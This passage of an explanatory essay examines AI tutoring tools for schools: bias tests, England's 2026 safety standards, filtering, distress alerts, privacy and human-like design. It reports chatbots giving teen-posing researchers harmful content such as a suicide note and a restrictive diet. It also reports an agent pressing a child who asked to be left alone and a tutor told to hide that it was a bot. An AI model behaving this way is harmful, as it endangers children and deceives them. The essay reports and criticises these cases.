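A tutor could do well on all these tests and still teach some groups of pupils worse than others. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues held the question and the simulated student constant and changed only the description of the student in the tutor's instructions. One version might mention a female student and the other a male one. The comparisons covered gender, immigration background, first language and family income. Five tutors worked through up to 907 mathematics questions and 500 each in physics and chemistry.

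A language model scored each tutor on recognising mistakes, withholding the answer, guiding in steps, giving a usable next step and correcting in a suitable tone. For each criterion, the researchers ranked the differences between paired conversations by size and calculated

r = (ranks favouring group A − ranks favouring group B) ÷ (sum of both)

A value of 0 means neither group did better overall. If all the differences were the same size, a value of 0.28 would mean one group did better in 64% of the pairs that differed. Zhao and colleagues treat values of 0.10 or higher as meaningful.

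The largest gaps involved first language and immigration, mostly in physics. Averaged over the five criteria, the first-language gap reached 0.281 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.206 for GPT-5-mini. Gaps for gender and income were smaller. The reinforcement-learning tutor from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had larger first-language gaps in all three subjects than the model it was built from. In mathematics, the gap rose from 0.069 to 0.144. Training made the tone of the tutor's corrections more even but its recognition of mistakes less even.

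A student's name alone could also change the teaching. Llama 3.1 8B was the most even-handed tutor when its instructions stated the student's group, but its average gap reached 0.205 when the instructions gave only names that differed in both gender and ethnicity. Testing only with stated groups would have missed this gap.

The smaller gaps need some caution because the averages ignore direction. They don't show which group got the better teaching, and chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. GPT-5-mini answered only 150 questions in physics. With that many pairs, a perfectly fair tutor would still show an average gap of about 0.08, or more if many pairs tied. GPT-5-mini's first-language gap is well above that, but a gap of 0.10 would be only slightly above it.

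Different treatment can also be good teaching. The teachers in Sierra Leone wanted Gemini to adapt its replies to their pupils, and a pupil who is still learning English may benefit from shorter sentences. Overlooking more of that pupil's mistakes is much harder to defend. EduFair-Bench can't test whether an adjustment helps, because its simulated student was always the same model with the same instructions, and was fluent in English even when the tutor simplified its language for a newcomer.

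## England's safety standards and the risks behind them

A benchmark such as SafeTutors tests how a tutor handles a lesson, but a pupil can also tell a chatbot about a diet, a quarrel at home or a wish to die. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out what schools in England should expect of AI products in both situations. Its 13 sections range from a product's stated purpose to manipulation.

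The guidance is mainly for companies that develop AI products and supply them to schools and colleges, though schools can also use it to compare products. Many suppliers build on another company's language model, but they are still responsible for showing that the whole product meets the standards, even where only the model's maker could fix a fault.

The first version of England's standards, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), came out in January 2025. It described outcomes and let developers decide how to achieve them. The update of 19 January 2026 added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. These are much more specific and list phrases that a product should avoid. Before the update, the department consulted more than a thousand young people. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies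 (2026) writes that many of the changes reflect those discussions, and suspects that many tools then in schools were not yet ready for the changes.

Chantler-Hicks, in *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'*, calls the standards "non-statutory", so a company commits no offence just by ignoring them. But some of what they cover is already law. Data-protection law applies to any product that handles pupils' personal information, and the Online Safety Act covers AI services that search live websites or let users share content with each other. A fractions tutor that does neither would fall outside that part of the Act.

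*Keeping Children Safe in Education* is statutory guidance that every school and college in England must follow. According to SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026*, the edition in force since 1 September 2026 refers schools to the AI standards for help with filtering and monitoring. A school that had never looked at the standards would therefore find it harder to defend its choice of chatbot, although the reference doesn't make every standard compulsory.

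### Filtering a whole conversation

Unlike a scripted tutor, a language model can write about almost anything in its training data, including drugs, weapons and self-harm, so developers add filters that check the pupil's messages and the model's replies.

The Department for Education expects filtering to work throughout a conversation and to take its context into account, because checking each message separately can miss a risk. For example, a pupil might ask how many calories an adult needs, mention a few minutes later that she is 13, and then ask for a week of meals at a third of that number. Each message could be harmless alone, but the other two make the last one alarming. Context should also prevent needless blocking, since a history pupil has good reason to ask about genocide. When a product does block something, it should tell the pupil why in language suited to their age.

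Tests of ordinary ChatGPT show that harmful replies can get past a filter. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) describes a study in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, pretended to be three 13-year-olds. One discussed self-harm and suicide, another eating disorders and the third substance abuse, each with 20 prepared prompts. About half of the replies contained harmful advice or information, according to Education Week (2025). The harmful replies included a suicide note, a restrictive diet and advice on hiding drunkenness at school. PBS reports that ChatGPT also often gave useful information, such as a crisis line.

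The researchers were looking for failures, so their result doesn't measure how often an ordinary pupil would receive such a reply. ChatGPT in 2025 was also not a school product. But many learning tools run on the same kinds of model, and instructions to teach fractions don't remove information about drugs from the model.

More recent tests involved ChatGPT for Teens, which comes closer to a learning tool. OpenAI launched it on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17, with several features for students. Weldon's *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* quotes the company as saying it was designed to help them "learn, think critically, deepen understanding". In October, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, called the product an "unacceptable risk". International Business Times' *ChatGPT For Teens is Facing New Safety Concerns*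 (2026) reports that it blocked many harmful requests but sometimes failed to recognise when a teenager needed outside help, which suggests that filtering was not the main problem.

A supplier may replace its language model several times a year, and a filter that worked well with the old one may miss things with the new one. The department expects suppliers to test each new version for safety before releasing it.

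### When a pupil is in distress

Scripted tutors can be unsafe in a different way. If a pupil in a lesson on forces told AutoTutor "I don't want to be here any more", the program would find little similarity to its expected answers and might well reply "What else?" A language model can recognise what the pupil may mean, which gives it a chance to get the pupil help. But open dialogue also makes such messages more likely, because pupils have somewhere to write them and something that seems to listen.

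Education Week (2025) reports a concern that teenagers who find a chatbot good at homework will assume it also gives good mental-health advice. In one test, someone posed as a teenager with clear signs of ADHD who planned to take time off from high school. Meta's chatbot encouraged the plan and asked what they would do with the free time.

The Department for Education lists signs that a product should detect. Some appear in the pupil's words, such as a mention of suicide or depression, or a phrase like "no one will help". Others appear in how the pupil uses the product, such as a sudden rise in requests for help, more use at night or repeated refusals to end a session.

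If the signs are milder, the product may point the pupil to suitable support pages. If they are more serious, it should alert the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. The school has to enter this person's contact details during setup, and the supplier should confirm them before the product goes live. The product should always direct the pupil to human help and never encourage secrecy.

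A suitable reply might be: "This sounds serious. Please speak to a teacher or someone at home today. Your school's safeguarding lead will get an alert about this message." This doesn't diagnose the pupil or promise confidentiality. The department also wants replies to be "non-validating", which makes sense if a pupil describes a delusion or a plan to starve themselves. But a developer who followed this too literally could produce very cold replies. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* gives an extreme example, in which a five-year-old told an AI toy "I love you" and it replied with a reminder to follow "the guidelines provided".

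Software that detects serious distress will produce many false alarms because such distress is rare in any one week. In a hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, five are in crisis in a given week. If the software detects four of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 995, the safeguarding lead receives about 14 alerts, about ten of them mistaken. More sensitive settings might catch the fifth pupil but would add more false alarms, and someone who deals with hundreds of false alarms a year may start to read alerts less carefully.

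Many alerts from Gaggle, which monitors what American pupils write on school accounts, turn out to be false alarms, according to Associated Press reporting cited by Gizmodo. A tutor that follows the whole conversation might do better than software that searches for worrying words, but it could still misread slang or a line from a play.

An alert also has to arrive in time. *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, 2026) says Common Sense Media's researchers found that ChatGPT for Teens did not promptly tell parents about unsafe conversations. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports more generally that promised safeguards did not work as described. The English standards leave providers to agree the timescale for high-risk alerts with each school. That is sensible during the school day, but a pupil may write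 at midnight, when the safeguarding lead is asleep. A school that lets pupils use a tutor at home needs to decide who, if anyone, will read an alert before morning.

### Who can read the conversation

These standards depend on records. The Department for Education expects products to log every prompt and response, measure how long each pupil spends on the product, and report signs of emotional attachment. It also expects them to store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, and to restrict access to authorised staff. These aims conflict, because a supplier that doesn't know which conversations will matter later has a reason to keep them all.

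As a compromise, the department says a report to a teacher should describe the nature of what a pupil has shared without revealing the content. It might show that one pupil has mentioned family matters six times this month, but not what the pupil said. That protects some privacy, though in a class of 30 a teacher can probably guess the rest. The safeguarding lead may need to read the pupil's words, since the six mentions could be about a grandmother's birthday or about being hit.

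Under a code from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, providers of children's services should clearly tell children when a product monitors them. This is fair, but it may also make pupils less willing to write freely. Pupils who hide a serious problem lose a chance of help, and those who don't admit confusion about fractions get worse tutoring. In *Chrysalis*, students admitted less uncertainty when they were teaching the agent than when it was tutoring them, even though nobody had suggested that a teacher might read their messages.

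Fortune (2025) describes two students at an American school who typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. The monitoring program Lightspeed recorded it anyway, and a fellow student said "they were taken away like five minutes later". Lightspeed's chief of staff, Amy Bennett, defended the software as a way for understaffed schools to notice bullying, self-harm or violence early and be "proactive rather than punitive". Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Gizmodo, argues that such monitoring has made police access to students' lives routine, even at home. These programs cover far more than a tutor's chat window. The English standards limit the records to monitoring and safeguarding, but a school might still feel obliged to pass an alarming message to the police.

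Data can also reach companies that have no need for it. The Los Angeles school district hired the start-up AllHere for $6 million to build a chatbot named "Ed". Chris Whiteley, a former senior engineer at AllHere, told the district's investigators that the software put pupils' identifying details into every prompt, even when they were irrelevant (Privacy International, *Whistleblower exposes security and privacy issues with school chatbot*). He had already warned the district by email, and Keierleber's *Whistleblower* (2024) reports that the company collapsed weeks later.

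Whatever a developer puts in the prompt goes to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. A tutor helping with 1/2 + 1/3 needs the pupil's last few messages, and perhaps a record of earlier mistakes, but not a name or address. The English standards also bar suppliers from using pupils' work to train a model or improve a product without permission, which must come from a parent or guardian if the pupil is under 18. Such records can be commercially valuable, as the archive behind TeachLM shows.

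### An attempt before the answer

The section on cognitive development deals with a more common problem than crisis or surveillance. In the words of Bridget Phillipson, in *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, AI "must encourage, not spoon feed". The standards translate this into a default order of help:

1. The product asks for a first step, or for what the pupil already understands.
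2. It gives a hint or part of the solution.
3. It gradually adds more detail.
4. It shows the full solution only after a genuine attempt.

Pupils should also face an obstacle, such as needing a teacher's approval, before they can switch from a coaching mode to one that gives full answers more readily. The locked accounts in Sierra Leone were one such obstacle.

The Turkish trial only partly supports this standard, because pupils whose tutor withheld solutions avoided the drop in exam scores but made no gain.

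The standard may also rule out some good teaching. By default, products should not provide "complete worked examples", though the department allows exceptions, such as for reviewing earlier material. But direct explanations can work well, as the AutoTutor experiments showed, and a beginner who has never seen common denominators may gain little from attempting a first step. It seems reasonable to show a full solution to 1/4 + 1/3 and then ask the pupil to try 1/2 + 1/3 alone, but a developer can't be sure that this counts as an exception.

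It is also hard to decide what counts as a genuine attempt. In Tennessee, pupils often answered Khanmigo's questions with just "6 x 8" or "idk". If the software accepts any reply, pupils will soon learn to type a random number before asking for the answer, but demanding a full explanation leaves a pupil who really is stuck without help. The best solution may be to ask easier questions until the pupil can answer one, though this takes patience from both the designer and the pupil.

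The Department for Education also expects products to report cognitive offloading to teachers, showing separately how often pupils ask for it and how much they get. For example, a pupil might ask for the full answer in 12 of 40 messages and be refused ten times. A teacher who saw only that the tutor gave two answers would miss that the pupil keeps trying to avoid the work.

Some of the suggested signs of offloading are less reliable. A pupil who pastes text into an answer box may have copied it from another chatbot or drafted it carefully in a word processor. A pupil with dyslexia may accept a long automatic completion because spelling is the hard part. A teacher would have good reason to ask how the pupil worked after seeing these reports, but they would be poor evidence for a punishment.

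### Attachment and persuasion

Common Sense Media found that more than 70% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for companionship and half use AI companions regularly, according to PBS. Education Week reports that about a third of those who had used a companion found talking to it as satisfying as talking to a real person. That would be worrying if chatbots were replacing friends, but the survey doesn't show whether they are. Teenagers may turn to chatbots because they already lack friends, or they may enjoy having both friends and chatbots to talk to.

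These figures cover companion apps and general chatbots, so they don't show how many pupils become attached to a mathematics tutor. Khanmigo and the reading tutor had the opposite problem: pupils seldom used them. A tutor is more likely to encourage attachment if it remembers the pupil, talks about personal matters and works with them for months, as a mentor agent does.

The two kinds of product are becoming harder to tell apart. ChatGPT for Teens offers study features inside a general chatbot, so a teenager can use it for homework and, later that evening, for help with a broken friendship. According to SWGfL, the current edition of *Keeping Children Safe in Education* counts harmful interactions with chatbots that simulate people as a "contact" risk, the category that also covers harmful contact with people online.

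To limit attachment, the Department for Education expects products to avoid prompting pupils to share personal or emotional matters. Products should also avoid lines such as "You can trust me" and "No one else will understand". They should remind pupils that AI can't replace human relationships, perhaps by suggesting that they ask a classmate. Products should also have time limits that pupils can't bypass, though teachers can override the limits if they record a reason.

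This means, oddly, that a product should detect a pupil's feelings but not ask about them. The agent at the robotics camp would have difficulty complying with that rule, because one of its planned questions asked how children felt about their work. The question is probably harmless when the answer is "annoyed that the wheel fell off". When told "leave me alone", however, the agent asked for "just one small thing" more, which is a clearer problem. The department counts persistent questioning as a way of artificially extending use unless it has a clear teaching purpose, and also warns against changing how a product responds when a pupil tries to leave.

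The standards on manipulation cover tools for teachers as well as pupils. Products should not flatter, deceive, claim unjustified confidence, or use guilt or fear to motivate users. The department's examples of manipulation include "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" and "Your peers have already completed this task". Products should also keep advertising out of teaching and avoid steering users towards paid options. A company that earns more when pupils stay longer has a reason to make leaving difficult. Education minister Paul Waugh has raised a similar concern about game-like features that increase screen time, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech 'Wild West' for schools, warns minister* (2026).

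A good tutor would already follow some of these rules. Calling a pupil's wrong answer brilliant is also bad teaching, and in the biology trial, praise from the agent did not improve learning. The ban on guilt is harder to apply to teachable agents, because the protégé effect may depend partly on children feeling responsible for their computer pupil. Encouraging that feeling is not cruel, but a designer could use it to keep children from leaving by making the computer pupil look sadder each time they tried to stop.

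### Names, faces and "I think"

The standards and the agents that researchers have built conflict most sharply over human-like design. The Department for Education expects developers not to imply that a product has emotions, consciousness, identity or personhood. Products should avoid "I think" and use phrases about their function, such as "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data". They should not have names, avatars or characters that could suggest a person, and should not try to build personal relationships.

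There is an exception for role-play that has a time limit, a teaching purpose and a clear frame, so that the pupil can see where it starts and ends. The department's example is language practice, where software might play a waiter in a Paris café for ten minutes. Several of the agents described earlier are much harder to place:

| Agent | Human-like feature | Likely position under the standards |
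|---|---|---|
| AutoTutor | A talking head | Discouraged, unless the task needs it |
| Betty's Brain | A named character that children teach | Arguable, since it is role-play but can last for weeks |
| Ruffle&Riley | A student character and a professor | Easier to justify for the student than for the professor |
| LearnLM in the Eedi trial | A human name, with instructions to hide that it was a bot | In conflict with the standards on both personas and deception |
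| TeachLM | A style learned from mentors who build rapport over months | In conflict, if it tries to build a personal relationship |

The Eedi trial took place before the update. TeachLM was built for American students, so the English standards matter only if someone offers it to schools in England.

The case for characters is strongest for teachable agents. In the fever lesson, children worked harder because they believed the character was their pupil, so a rule that removed the character could take away that motivation. There is also a case for mentor characters. Polygence's human mentors spent up to a quarter of the first session building rapport, and a student who doesn't feel comfortable may not admit that they have never written code.

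However, this is only indirect evidence that rapport with software helps anyone learn. The mentors were people, and the time they spent on rapport doesn't show that rapport improved the projects. The extra effort that children make for a computer pupil has not always raised their test scores. None of the trials described so far compared what pupils learned from a friendly version of a tutor with what others learned from a plain version of it.

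The first objection to characters is that AI that mimics people's social cues can, as Phillipson said, lead children to "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure". She was especially concerned about young pupils and those with special educational needs, who may find it harder to remember that the character isn't a person. In her speech, she referred to experts and research but didn't name a study. The surveys of companion users are consistent with her concern, but they don't separate the effect of giving an AI a name or a face from the effect of designing it to be a friend.

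One rule for both kinds of agent seems too blunt, because their risks differ. Children can't confide in Betty, because the program accepts no free text. A mentor that talks freely with a teenager for six months could learn a great deal about them. If it asks why a student wants to study phones and sleep, for example, the student may say that their parents shout at night. The mentor would then need to respond with care, direct the student to a person and return to the project, without becoming the one the student confides in every evening.

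The standards would still allow much of a mentor's useful work, which doesn't require the product to have a name or a life story. A product may remember what a student says if it is directly relevant to learning, so it could recall that they can't code, ask about last week's survey and help them narrow the question. Even the awkward "this system" phrasing is often unnecessary, because a sentence like "Check the second step" doesn't refer to the product at all.

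Suppliers still have to judge when a product's name becomes a persona. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* explains how Skye, the company's spoken mathematics tutor, measures up to the 13 standards. A voice and a first name could easily give a child the impression that Skye is a person, yet a school might reasonably see "Skye" as a brand name. To help with such questions, the department has been working with the University of Oxford on a public set of examples. The university's *Call for Submissions* invited people to submit imagined products that meet the standards, break them, or fall in between.

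### Certification, and binding rules elsewhere

Schools currently have little more than a supplier's word that a product meets the standards. The government rejected amendments to a schools bill that would have introduced clear standards for classroom technology, saying only that it would "consider consulting" on certification, according to the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity. In November 2026, it published a plan for a certification scheme run by the Department for Education. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the proposal followed an ICO report on repeated gaps in companies' compliance, and that ministers may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. The scheme would cover AI tutoring tools (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026).

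How the scheme tests products will matter as much as whether companies have to join. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, told a parliamentary inquiry that existing checks rely on documents and don't test whether systems work safely in real conditions. Because a crisis policy is easy to write, an inspector would learn more by posing as a distressed pupil halfway through a long algebra lesson and timing how long the alert took to reach someone.

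The question is becoming urgent because the government also plans to offer AI tutoring to disadvantaged pupils. Kenney (2026) reports in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* that human tutors fear the tools will lack human oversight and have asked for talks before the tutoring starts. The English standards rely on filters, alerts and reports, and do not expect a person to approve each message, which tutors did in the Eedi trial.

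Some rules outside England are already binding, though most cover only part of what England's standards cover. The privacy specialist Amelia Vance told Education Week (2025) that under FERPA, the US federal student-privacy law, schools need parents' consent before they tell pupils to use a consumer chatbot, even for homework, if the school can't control how the chatbot handles pupils' data.

California has had a law on companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also regularly remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine. The law defines a companion chatbot by its human-like manner and its ability to meet social needs over repeated conversations. A plain fractions tutor would probably fall outside that definition, but a mentor with a personality and a long memory might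 fall within it.

The English standards encourage developers to detect "negative emotional cues in language or behaviour". By contrast, since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data such as a face or voice, so a tutor could still look for signs of distress in a pupil's typed words. A spoken tutor that judged distress from a pupil's tone of voice would have to qualify for the safety exception.
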